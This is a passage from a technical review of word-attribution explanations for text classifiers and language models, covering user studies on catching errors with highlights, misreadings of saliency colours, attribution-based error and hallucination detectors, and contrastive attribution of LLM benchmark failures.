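| DeepLIFT, single words | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| random words | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| random phrases | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

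People shown LIME's words chose the network's answer nearly as reliably when it was wrong as when it was right. The reviews have only two classes, so grading against the gold label would reverse the sign, turning 0.64 into −0.64. An excellent explanation of an error can therefore look like a failure under the grading that Lu and colleagues used.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni count these scores as a success, since convincing evidence for a wrong class can help developers understand a network's weakness. But someone who sees only the three highlighted words and doesn't know the correct answer would probably accept the error, because the words look like good reasons for the prediction. DeepLIFT's words gave people much less reason to accept the wrong answers than the right ones, but they also supported the right answers less strongly.

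LIME was the best method in this study but the worst in the later one. The studies used different networks and texts, but LIME's settings may matter too. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 5,000 altered copies of each text. Lu and colleagues used their software's default settings and did not report how many copies this produced. LIME found planted cues less reliably with fewer copies, so too few copies might explain some of the odd words it chose in the later study.

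Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also tested whether people could correct predictions that the network was unsure about (probability below 0.7). People saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and three words or phrases each for and against the prediction, but not the text. This time the correct answer was the gold label. On the reviews, average scores were between 0.47 and 0.60 when the network was right, depending on the method, and between −0.40 and −0.55 when it was wrong, so people mostly repeated the network's errors. Random words scored −0.43 when the network was wrong, about as well as the best method.

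Highlights did expose an error in some cases. The network gave one abstract a 0.48 probability of being physics and only 0.07 of being computer science, the correct class. One method highlighted "armed bandit settings with", "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients" as evidence for physics. The participant recognised the vocabulary of machine learning and confidently chose computer science. The highlights exposed the error because the method had failed to find convincing evidence for the prediction.

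People also had trouble telling a good network from a poor one. They saw the same reviews with highlights from two networks, whose F1 scores were 0.90 and 0.81, and chose the network that seemed more reasonable. Every highlighting method scored close to zero, and even the best did not differ significantly from random highlights.

### Catching errors with the whole text in view

Readers of highlighted text normally see the rest of it too, which gives them a better chance to notice that a prediction is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with RoBERTa and about 100 crowd workers in each condition. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. RoBERTa's recommendation was wrong for 8 of them. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and earned a bonus for more than 90% accuracy, which they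 couldn't reach by always agreeing with RoBERTa.

Without help, participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 84% for RoBERTa alone. Those who saw RoBERTa's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw LIME highlights for the recommended class were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different.

This average combines two opposite effects. Highlights made participants more accurate when RoBERTa was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they made people more likely to accept its answer in both cases. Bansal and colleagues present the exact rates only in charts. There were 42 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones, so a gain of one percentage point on the right ones cancels a loss of about five points on the wrong ones. Reporting only overall accuracy could easily hide such a loss.

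Book reviews were an exception, as highlights improved accuracy by 5% when RoBERTa was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those errors were obvious to people, who may have learned to trust the recommendations less. Participants in the book-review task were also the most likely to report ignoring the recommendations.

One of the researchers selected a short, convincing phrase for each class by hand. Participants found these explanations more useful than LIME's, by 53% to 38% on the beer reviews, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. Participants mentioned using the explanations in 138 of the 409 comments that Bansal and colleagues analysed, but mentioned using them to check the reasoning behind a recommendation in only 17. Others used the explanations to read faster.

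RoBERTa's confidence was a better warning of errors than the highlights were. In each set of reviews, 7 of the 8 errors were among the 25 predictions with the lowest confidence. A participant who took extra care with those 25 would have checked nearly all the errors without any highlights. Bansal and colleagues used this pattern, showing evidence for both classes when confidence was low and only for the predicted class when it was high. People then agreed with RoBERTa less often on uncertain predictions, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

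Toxicity classifiers are a more consequential test, since moderators may have to decide whether to remove a post. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) gave people advice from an unreliable classifier and asked them to predict whether others would generally find social media posts toxic. Attribution scores did not help people spot the classifier's errors. *BiasX* (2023) reports better results with explanations written as sentences, which helped moderators recognise subtly toxic posts in a study with more than 450 participants. Such sentences can state what a post implies, even when no word in the post expresses it.

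### Newer studies with language models

Highlights generated by a language model can still make wrong answers more believable. In *HoT* (2025), the model marks the facts in a question that its answer relies on, and it generates these marks as part of its text rather than from attribution scores. Participants had up to two minutes to check each answer to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions. Highlights made them about 15 seconds faster but tended to make them believe that an answer was correct. *HoT* nevertheless estimates that highlights improve accuracy across a dataset, which is possible even if people catch fewer errors, as long as most answers are right.

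A poor explanation doesn't necessarily make people doubt an answer. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI advice on tutoring, describes earlier research in which most participants who saw a flawed explanation for a correct decision tried to make sense of the explanation instead of questioning the decision. Misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in written explanations. People were more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations contradicted each other.

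Access to evidence from outside the model may be more useful. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants saw a claim, a model's verdict and its certainty. Some also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the model's uncertainty. All could open two passages of evidence. Participants with explanations did not over-rely on the model more than those without, and their comments show that they often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. A highlighted review offers no such independent check, because the highlights only mark words the reader already has.

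In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that detects fake reviews, the vast majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively, though a few thought it could save time. One asked for a short note beside the highlights explaining why the words were relevant. Participants also took the explanations to describe both the review and the software's reasoning. Highlights make the two easy to confuse, since a marked phrase could be a suspicious feature of the review or merely something that influenced the software.

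### How people misread highlights

People may also misjudge the importance that a word's highlighting represents. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 short English review sentences with coloured words and asked how important, from 1 to 7, one word in each had been to the model. The colours came from random scores, and no model was involved. The workers only had to translate the depth of a colour into a number.

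Schuff and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to about 7,400 ratings to separate the effect of colour from everything else. Colour had by far the strongest effect, as it should, but other features also mattered:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise.
- **Sentence length.** The same colour seemed less important in a longer sentence.
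- **Sentiment.** Strongly positive or negative words seemed more important than neutral words of the same colour.
- **The other colours.** A word seemed less important when more of the words around it had higher scores.
- **Practice.** Ratings rose as workers saw more sentences.

The sentiment effect is the most troubling for anyone who uses highlights to check a sentiment classifier. Workers' answers about what had mattered to the model partly reflected what would have mattered to them. In "Room was amazing .", one worker gave the full stop a 3 despite its red colour, and commented that it was unclear why a full stop would be important. A reader like this would tend to overlook strange highlights that might reveal a faulty model and overrate the sensible ones.

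A German version of the study, with 25 participants and a supposed fact-checking model, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and practice. An English study that used integrated gradients scores instead of random ones again found an effect of word length.

Neighbouring words can also distort how people interpret the highlighting. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the experiment with 100 participants and 150 sentences from Wikipedia, using random scores for some participants and Shapley values for the others. Word length again had an effect with both types of score.

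With random scores, in a phrase such as "New York", a deeply coloured "New" made a medium-coloured "York" seem more important. When neighbouring words were not part of the same phrase, a deeply coloured word made a medium-coloured one seem less important. With Shapley values, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that this is because the Shapley values of neighbouring words, unlike random scores, depend on one another.

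The same attribution score can therefore look different to a reader depending on the word's position. In "not good", for example, the colour of one word might affect how important the other seems, although the method scored them separately. Jacovi and colleagues question whether software should keep presenting scores word by word.

Changing the display removes some of these distortions. Schuff and colleagues replaced the coloured backgrounds with bars of equal width above the words, and the effect of word length disappeared. They also tried adjusting the colours to offset the errors their statistical model predicted. This removed the effect of practice but replaced the original distortion from word length with a different one. Most of the other effects remained with both displays.

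## Predicting a classifier's errors from its attribution scores

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews, RoBERTa's confidence indicated its errors better than the highlights did. But participants only glanced at a few coloured words. A program can compare the exact score of every word with the scores from hundreds of earlier predictions, so it might detect signs of error that people miss.

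Attribution scores can help predict a classifier's errors, but usually only slightly. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) trained a program to recognise a model's errors on five datasets. Adding attribution scores to the program's other inputs improved its accuracy by less than two percentage points on four of them. When they applied the program to a new dataset, it was often worse at identifying errors than the model's own confidence.

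### A second model that looks for errors

Researchers usually start by running the classifier on texts with gold labels and recording whether each prediction is right. They then condense each text's attribution scores into a fixed set of features, such as the highest score or the total score of the nouns. A second model, the error detector, learns to predict "right" or "wrong" from these features, and researchers test it on other texts.

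An error detector trained on attribution scores may succeed merely by recovering the classifier's confidence. If the attribution method satisfies completeness, the detector can compute that confidence by adding up the scores. A fair test therefore also trains a detector on the confidence without the attribution scores.

The scores can help further only if their pattern matters as well as their sum. The attack classifier gives "Troops close bombed bridges" a logit of −0.3, and it would give the same logit to a text of twelve words that each score +0.1, so it is equally confident in both cases that there is no attack. But if most of the texts it misclassified in the past contained one word with a high score for "attack", a detector could learn to distrust the prediction for the headline and accept the one for the other text.

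A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the rate of correct answers, so that predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) instead measures only how well the score ranks predictions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a classifier makes three correct predictions, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two wrong ones, with 0.80 and 0.60. If each correct prediction is paired with each wrong one, the correct prediction has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The average confidence is 0.79 but only 60% of the predictions are right, so the classifier is overconfident. Subtracting 0.19 from every confidence would correct the average and leave the AUROC unchanged. *Neither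 Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) makes the same distinction between ranking and calibration when it uses AUROC to test whether a language model's confidence predicts correct answers.

### Attribution scores as a measure of confidence

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, tested whether attribution scores reveal how confident a classifier is. They trained BERT, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM on e-SNLI, on long film reviews and on tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. Their reasoning was that when a classifier recognises a clear pattern, the words in it should score high for the predicted class and low for the others. With two classes, the predicted class *k* and the other class *c*, they add up the differences:

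$$SD=\sum_i\big(s_{i,k}-s_{i,c}\big)$$

With three classes, the inputs are the largest, smallest and average difference for each word. A logistic regression estimates the classifier's confidence from these inputs, and the test result is the average size of the error in its estimates.

BERT is nearly always very confident, so you can estimate its confidence well by ignoring the words and always giving the average. Atanasova and colleagues therefore also ran the test on data in which they repeated the low-confidence examples until all levels of confidence were equally common. The table shows the average error on the tweets in this version. Occlusion replaces one word at a time with zeros and measures the change in the output.

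| Method | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.169 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| LIME | 0.232 | 0.202 | 0.218 |
| occlusion | 0.247 | 0.250 | 0.259 |
| gradient times input, averaged | 0.237 | 0.135 | 0.268 |
| gradient, L2 norm | 0.255 | 0.248 | 0.273 |

The L2 norm, which has no sign, revealed almost nothing about confidence compared with random scores, which gave an error of 0.260. Yet it was the best method for finding planted cues in BERT.

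Atanasova and colleagues expected Shapley values, LIME and occlusion to do well because these methods compute their scores from changes in the model's confidence. Shapley values probably have a further advantage because of completeness, which means that summing the differences between two classes' scores gives the difference between the classes' outputs, apart from the baseline's contribution. Gradient times input may have done well on the CNN for a similar reason, since the CNN is built from piecewise linear steps, for which the method comes close to completeness.

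A low error in this test shows only that the scores reflect the classifier's confidence. If the classifier is confidently wrong, these scores will make the wrong prediction look safe. Its confidence can also be read directly from the output, without computing attributions.

### Whether more accurate classifiers agree better with people

Atanasova and colleagues also compared the attribution scores with words that annotators had marked. They ranked each text's words by score and, for each marked word, calculated the share of marked words among those ranked up to and including it. They averaged these shares within each text and then across texts, so a ranking that puts all the marked words first gets 1. They computed the attribution scores for the gold label's class, so on a misclassified text this measures agreement with the evidence for the correct label.

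The table compares this agreement with each network's F1. The last column gives the agreement for networks with random starting weights and no training.

| Dataset (agreement of random scores) | Network | F1 | Gradient | Shapley values | LIME | Gradient, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (0.297) | BERT | 0.892 | 0.614 | 0.511 | 0.465 | 0.255 |
| | LSTM | 0.793 | 0.502 | 0.396 | 0.429 | 0.411 |
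| | CNN | 0.768 | 0.600 | 0.471 | 0.466 | 0.339 |
| Film reviews (0.079) | BERT | 0.856 | 0.187 | 0.168 | 0.127 | 0.079 |
| | CNN | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.125 | 0.091 |
| | LSTM | 0.567 | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.106 |
| Tweets (0.573) | BERT | 0.781 | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.499 |
| | CNN | 0.730 | 0.816 | 0.789 | 0.737 | 0.593 |
| | LSTM | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.605 | 0.638 | 0.546 |

Atanasova and colleagues report figures that only partly support their claim that agreement with people is always lower for the CNN and LSTM than for BERT, and their inference that better models have higher agreement. On the tweets, agreement is higher for the CNN than for BERT when measured with gradients or Shapley values, although the CNN's F1 is five points lower. On e-SNLI, the LSTM has a higher F1 than the CNN but lower agreement under every method in the table, an exception they acknowledge.

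The results from untrained networks are a stronger reason for caution. On e-SNLI, the gradients of an untrained LSTM, with an F1 of only 0.176, match the words people marked better than the trained LSTM's Shapley values do. On the film reviews, training raised the LSTM's F1 from 0.363 to 0.567, but it raised the agreement between the gradients and the marked words only from 0.106 to 0.108. Some of the agreement must therefore come from the network's design and the position of the marked words.

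In hate speech detection, the answer depends on how one measures agreement between attribution scores and human rationales. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the dataset of that name, compared classifiers trained with and without human rationales. It took the five words with the highest LIME scores in each post and compared them with the annotators' rationales in two ways. The stricter measure compares whole passages and counts a match only if the words found in both passages make up more than half of the words found in either. The looser one gives credit for each matching word.

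| Classifier | Accuracy | Passage match (F1) | Word match (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on rationales | 0.698 | 0.112 | 0.452 |
| BERT | 0.690 | 0.118 | 0.468 |
| recurrent with attention, trained on rationales | 0.629 | 0.174 | 0.407 |
| convolutional and recurrent | 0.627 | 0.167 | 0.385 |
| recurrent with attention | 0.621 | 0.162 | 0.386 |
| recurrent | 0.595 | 0.162 | 0.361 |

The two BERT classifiers are the most accurate, and their attributions match human annotations best on single words but worst on passages. Mathew and colleagues conclude that high-performing classifiers do not always give plausible explanations, which holds for passages but not for single words. They also show an antisemitic post that the annotators labelled hate speech. According to LIME, BERT relied on several of the words the annotators had marked, yet both BERT classifiers labelled the post offensive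 rather than hate speech, while the four less accurate classifiers labelled it correctly.

The gold labels in this dataset are uncertain. Three people labelled each post, and in 919 of the 20,148 posts they chose three different classes. Eilertsen and colleagues' classifier appeared to get 597 of the 1,922 test posts wrong. Two researchers experienced in hate speech detection reviewed those 597 posts and found problems with the labels in 335 of them. They did not review the posts where the classifier agreed with the label, so they may have missed other bad labels. An error detector trained on this dataset would partly learn to predict where the annotators had been inconsistent.

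Testing whether highlights predict a classifier's errors requires comparing the highlights for that classifier's correct and incorrect predictions. Even a perfect correlation across classifiers would not show which texts a classifier gets wrong, because BERT's highlights could match people's better than the LSTM's do on every text and still be equally sensible for its errors and its correct predictions.

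### Detecting errors on unfamiliar data

Ye and Durrett made that comparison for models working on data unlike their training data. They applied a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD to three other question sets. SQuAD-Adv adds a sentence to each paragraph that is worded much like the question but contains a false answer. TriviaQA uses passages from the web, and HotpotQA includes questions that take several steps of reasoning. They also applied a RoBERTa classifier trained on MNLI to QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and to MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

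Their error detector uses the total attribution of each type of word. For a property *v*, such as "proper noun in the question", the feature is

$$F_v=\sum_{i:\;\text{word } i \text{ has property } v}s_i$$

If answers tend to be wrong when the proper nouns in the question have low scores, the detector can learn this from examples. It could then catch errors on questions like the one about the Broncos, where the decisive proper noun had the lowest score.

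For each dataset, Ye and Durrett trained the detector on 500 labelled examples and tested it on the rest, averaging over 20 random splits. The table shows how often the detector correctly predicted whether the model was right. The detector without attributions still uses the model's probabilities and the types of words in the text. The last column shows the average gain from adding LIME scores, with its standard deviation.

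| New dataset | Model's own accuracy (%) | Confidence alone | Without attributions | With LIME scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 62.1 | 62.6 | 63.6 | 70.3 | 6.7 ± 1.6 |
| TriviaQA | 53.2 | 67.0 | 71.2 | 72.0 | 0.8 ± 0.4 |
| HotpotQA | 50.7 | 63.1 | 64.7 | 65.7 | 1.0 ± 0.4 |
| QNLI | 50.5 | 50.5 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 1.0 ± 0.4 |
| MRPC | 57.2 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 73.6 | 1.8 ± 1.3 |

Confidence is almost useless on SQuAD-Adv, since always answering "right" would do about as well. LIME scores help considerably. If the system answers only the quarter of questions that the detector rates most likely to be answered correctly, its average F1 is 92.3 with LIME scores, 82.9 without attributions and 72.4 with confidence alone. This is good evidence that attribution scores can carry information about errors that the model's confidence lacks. But SQuAD-Adv was artificially built to mislead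 models in one particular way, and the gains on the other four datasets are small. SHAP scores gave slightly smaller gains than LIME on all five.

The QNLI and MRPC results mean something different because these tasks have only two answers. Detecting that the classifier is wrong therefore also identifies the right answer. The MNLI classifier is no better than guessing on QNLI, so the detector has in effect learned the task itself from 500 examples, with little help from attributions.

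With only 100 labelled examples, the detector with LIME scores still ranked answers better than confidence alone on all three question sets. The detector without attributions ranked them worse than confidence on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. But if the model can be retrained, the labels may be more useful for that. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on the same 500 examples and then relying on its confidence worked better than the detector on SQuAD-Adv and HotpotQA, though slightly worse on TriviaQA. Computing LIME or SHAP scores also requires running the model many times for every text.

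Ye and Durrett then tested whether a detector trained on one question set works on another. They measured the average F1 as the system answered a growing share of the questions, starting with the most trusted, and took the area under the resulting curve. Unlike an AUROC, this area also depends on how good the answers are.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Confidence alone | Detector with LIME scores |
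|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | 76.7 | 72.9 |
| SQuAD-Adv | HotpotQA | 75.7 | 71.4 |
| TriviaQA | SQuAD-Adv | 70.9 | 69.3 |
| HotpotQA | SQuAD-Adv | 70.9 | 68.8 |
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.9 |

In four of the six cases, the detector did worse than confidence alone. The large gain on SQuAD-Adv evidently came from patterns specific to that dataset. The two successful transfers are between sets of ordinary questions, where a simpler detector using only probabilities and text lengths did nearly as well (76.7 and 77.0).

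Transfer worked better when ordinary SQuAD questions were part of both the training and the test data. The detector with LIME scores then did best in all nine combinations of question sets, including the four that had failed. For example, a detector trained on SQuAD and TriviaQA scored 90.9 on a mixture of SQuAD and SQuAD-Adv, compared with 85.0 for confidence alone. Such a detector is therefore likely to help more when a model faces a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions than when it is moved to an entirely new source of text.

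### Error detectors for language models

For large language models, most of this research concerns hallucinations, fluent answers that are false or unsupported by the source material. In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023) expected integrated gradients to concentrate on a few words of the question when the answer is right and to spread over many when it is wrong. They show one pair of questions that fits this pattern. The scores concentrate on "town" and "island" when Falcon-40B correctly answers which Mediterranean island the resort town of Sliema is on, but spread over the whole question when it names the wrong Scottish hero as guardian of Scotland.

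Integrated gradients were a poor guide to errors in tests by Snyder and colleagues, who trained separate detectors on integrated gradients, output probabilities, attention weights and internal activations. The detector based on integrated gradients was close to random in more than half of the cases, while the one based on attention weights reached an AUROC of up to 0.81. *DioR* (2025) nevertheless uses the spread of integrated gradients to judge whether a language model knows enough to answer.

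An AUROC of about 0.8 is useful for sorting many predictions but gives little information about any single one. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 texts, and a detector flags 80 of the 100 errors and 180 of the correct predictions, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Only 20 of the 740 unflagged predictions are wrong, an error rate of 2.7% compared with 10% overall. But 69% of the flagged predictions are correct, and a reader can't tell whether a particular unflagged prediction is one of the 20 errors.

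*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) groups attributions by part of speech, as Ye and Durrett did, to check answers that a language model bases on retrieved documents. It divides the probability of each generated token among seven sources, including the user's question, the documents and the layers thought to store the model's own knowledge. In one analysis, a response was more likely to be a hallucination when the documents contributed little to its nouns.

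Lu, Lu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on five language models. However, the seven shares add up to the token's probability, so their detector also receives the model's confidence. Its overall success therefore does not show how much dividing the probability by source helps. The detector also covers a narrower kind of error, since a response counts as a hallucination if it conflicts with the documents, which the researchers assume to be correct.

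A model's uncertainty is hard to beat as a predictor of its errors. *LLM Microscope* (2025) predicts whether answers to TriviaQA questions are correct, and two measures of uncertainty in the final layer were the most important features for every language model tested. Confidence obtained by prompting the models was less reliable because it was systematically too high. *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tests its attention features against the probability and entropy of the output.

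Attention can be a strong signal of hallucination when the prompt contains the evidence. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) measures how widely the last token's attention is spread in the first layer. On HaluEval-QA, where each question comes with a passage of relevant knowledge, this measure alone separates hallucinated from supported answers with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941, depending on the model. Attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. The same result does not hold on datasets without such a passage, where the prompt contains no supporting words.

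## Tracing errors of large language models back to words in the prompt

The detectors in the previous section estimate whether an answer is wrong. A developer who already knows that an answer is wrong will want to find the words in the prompt that caused the error. Attribution scores are more useful for this when they explain why the model gave the wrong answer instead of the right one, because a single word can support both.

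In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to mistakes that small language models made on common benchmarks. In 34 of 57 failures, they could tell from the highlighted words what had gone wrong. But they included only mistakes that a single different token would have corrected, and they judged for themselves whether a heatmap explained a mistake.

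### How a language model gives a label

A language model predicts the token that follows a prompt by computing a logit for every token in its vocabulary. To use it as a classifier, a developer can write "Is this news item about business or science? Answer with one word", add the item, and see which of the two label tokens has the higher logit. Attribution methods then explain that label token's logit by giving every token in the prompt a score.

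The developer can also give the model a classification head (a small output layer with one logit per class) and fine-tune it on labelled texts. The model then works much like the BERT classifiers in earlier sections.

When attribution scores are computed for a label token, the instructions receive some of the attribution because they are part of the input. "Answer with one word" may raise the logits of "business" and "science" equally, relative to the thousands of other tokens in the vocabulary. Those words affect the output, since without them the model might begin its reply with "This", but they don't help it choose between the labels.

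Contrastive attribution removes such shared support by explaining the difference between two logits:

$$\Delta=\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\ell_{\text{right}}=h\cdot(u_{\text{wrong}}-u_{\text{right}})$$

Here *h* is the model's final internal state, a list of numbers, and *u* is the list of weights that turns this state into the logit of a particular token. A word's score is positive if the word pushed the model towards the wrong label and negative if it pushed the model towards the right one.

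Suppose a model labels the headline "Phone software flaw dents profit" as science, but its gold label is business. The numbers are invented and, for simplicity, the contributions add up.

| Part of the prompt | Logit of "business" | Logit of "science" | Difference (science − business) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "phone" | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| "software" | +0.2 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| "flaw" | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
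| "dents" | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| "profit" | +1.4 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| instructions | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| **total** | **3.9** | **4.2** | **+0.3** |

"Phone" is the most salient word for the right label, ahead of "profit", and nearly as salient as "software" for the wrong one. But it adds the same amount to both logits, so deleting it would not change the model's preference for science. The last column shows that "software" contributed most to the error and that "profit" was the main evidence against it.

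Explaining a difference also makes one technical choice less important. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, explained the same tokens by their logit, their log-probability and their probability, and got different rankings of the prompt's words. The rank correlations were between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token:

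$$\log p_k=\ell_k-\log\sum_m e^{\ell_m}$$

Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's cancels that term, so contrastive scores are the same for logits and log-probabilities. They can differ for probabilities.

### Why this label and not that one

Jacovi and Goldberg brought contrastive explanation to text classification in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They took it from research on how people explain things, according to which people who ask "why this?" usually mean "why this rather than that?" For example, thirst can explain why someone drank, but not why he chose water over tea.

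Their method uses highlighted passages instead of scores, and it works on one prediction at a time:

1. The user picks another label, usually the one she thinks is right, and highlights the words that she thinks support it.
2. The program hides all the other words and runs the classifier again. If the classifier doesn't choose the user's label, it does not treat her words as sufficient evidence for it.
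3. If it does choose her label, the program searches for the smallest set of extra words that switches the prediction back.

The extra words are the ones that outweighed the user's evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg also trained the classifier on texts with randomly hidden words to make such inputs more familiar to it.

They tried this on AG News items that BERT had misclassified, with the gold label as the alternative. One item, headed "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit", has the gold label business, but BERT classified it as science and technology. Given only the body of the item, BERT predicted business. Adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the title switched the prediction back to science and technology.

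This usefully traces the error to the title, but the body also begins with "Siemens", so one more mention of the same name changed BERT's answer. That suggests a near tie between the two labels more than a clear reason for choosing science. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate their method with four news items and do not measure how often it finds a sensible cause.

### Mistakes on four benchmarks

Tan and colleagues used scores instead of passages. Their method, AttnLRP, starts with the logit difference at the output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it among the numbers that contributed to it. In practice, this means multiplying the input by a gradient computed with altered rules. The scores may not add up exactly to the logit difference.

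They collected failures from two models in the open Qwen3 family, one with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 4 billion.

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures collected | Share analysed | Average input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following explicit instructions | 0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | multi-step tasks with software tools | 4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | mathematics problems | 0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
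| EvalPlus | writing code | 0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

A long wrong answer does not come with two labels to compare, as a misclassified review does, so Tan and colleagues looked for the error token in each failure, the first token at which the answer went wrong. Four larger language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, proposed candidates, and people checked those on which at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models agreed on the exact token in 56% to 74% of failures, and to within three tokens in 87% to 89%.

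The researchers then looked for a contrast token, the highest-ranked alternative that would have led the model to a correct answer. They kept a failure only if such a token existed and the error token's logit was more than 1 higher, which makes the error token at least 2.7 times as probable.

These rules removed nearly four-fifths of the failures. On IFEval and GAIA2, the requirement for a valid contrast token alone removed about two-thirds. The remaining mistakes each depend on a single token, so the results provide little evidence about failures where the model misunderstood the whole task or was unable to finish it.

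Tan and colleagues first checked whether a heatmap of the input showed the cause of each remaining failure. When it did not, they drew an attribution graph, which follows the scores from token to token through the model's layers. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmap showed the cause of most failures. On MATH, neither method explained a substantial share of the failures.

An appendix covers 57 failures on the three benchmarks other than GAIA2. The heatmap gave no clue in 23 of them, leaving 34 (60%) that it explained. The percentages in the table imply about 145 failures on these benchmarks, and the paper does not explain the difference.

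In an early round of labelling for the same paper, annotators found an explanation, from either a heatmap or a graph, for 18 of 21 failures on IFEval, 12 of 19 on EvalPlus and 5 of 16 on MATH. The total of 35 is only one more than the 34 that heatmaps alone explained in the other count, so the graphs may have explained very few additional failures. This comparison is rough because some labels changed between the rounds.

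### What the heatmaps showed

The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was too little weight on relevant words. In one IFEval prompt, the user asks for a travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style without commas. The smaller model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted strongly against the comma, but it did so only in the 4-billion-parameter model.

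Tan and colleagues sorted 20 IFEval failures by pattern: 14 showed too little weight on relevant words, 1 showed too much weight on irrelevant words, and 5 showed both. The mistakes in this selection usually occurred when an important word was not highlighted.

Placing too much weight on irrelevant words was more common in code and tool use. In one task, the model had to write code that returns the even digits between two numbers, *a* and *b*, regardless of which is larger. The code should have started from the smaller number but started from *a*, and the heatmap showed a high score for "(a" in the task description.

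A model can also choose the wrong token when important words in the prompt have high scores in favour of the right one. One user asked a model to repeat a request and then suggest two names for a tonic, each in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request correctly, but then wrote "First", a word from the user's instructions, instead of opening the brackets. The word "brackets" and the bracket symbol in the prompt both counted substantially towards the right token, yet the logit for "First" was 5.25 higher, making it about 190 times as probable.

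As in the headline about the bombed bridges, other influences outweighed the right word. Tan and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace the result to the later layers, where "First" gained more support than the brackets did. They classed the failure as one the heatmap did not explain, though someone else might have counted it as explained because the heatmap had already given "First" a large score.

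Some mistakes cannot be traced to words in the prompt. In one MATH problem, the model had to calculate 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.415, but it miscalculated and wrote 0 instead of 1 after "1.4". In another MATH failure, the preference for the wrong token came mostly from the marker that opens every input. That marker has no content, so its influence resembles that of the constant in the attack classifier.

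### Who decides that a heatmap explains a mistake

Two annotators independently judged whether the heatmap, the graph or neither explained each failure. Before discussing their categories, they agreed in 71% of cases on IFEval, 50% on MATH and 47% on EvalPlus. Guessing among three equally common categories would give 33% agreement. They agreed on the type of failure in 39%, 40% and 58% of cases respectively.

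After they had settled their definitions, they agreed on the explanation for 88% of 34 EvalPlus failures and on the type for 83% of 24. Tan and colleagues report these later figures only for EvalPlus. With only 24 cases, the 95% confidence interval for agreement on the type runs from 64% to 93%.

Better agreement shows that two people can apply the same definitions, but not that the explanations are true. The annotators knew that the model had failed and what it should have written. Most words in a heatmap have low scores, so someone looking for a neglected word will often find one. Mixing in heatmaps of correct answers, or heatmaps with shuffled scores, would have tested for this, but the paper reports no such comparison.

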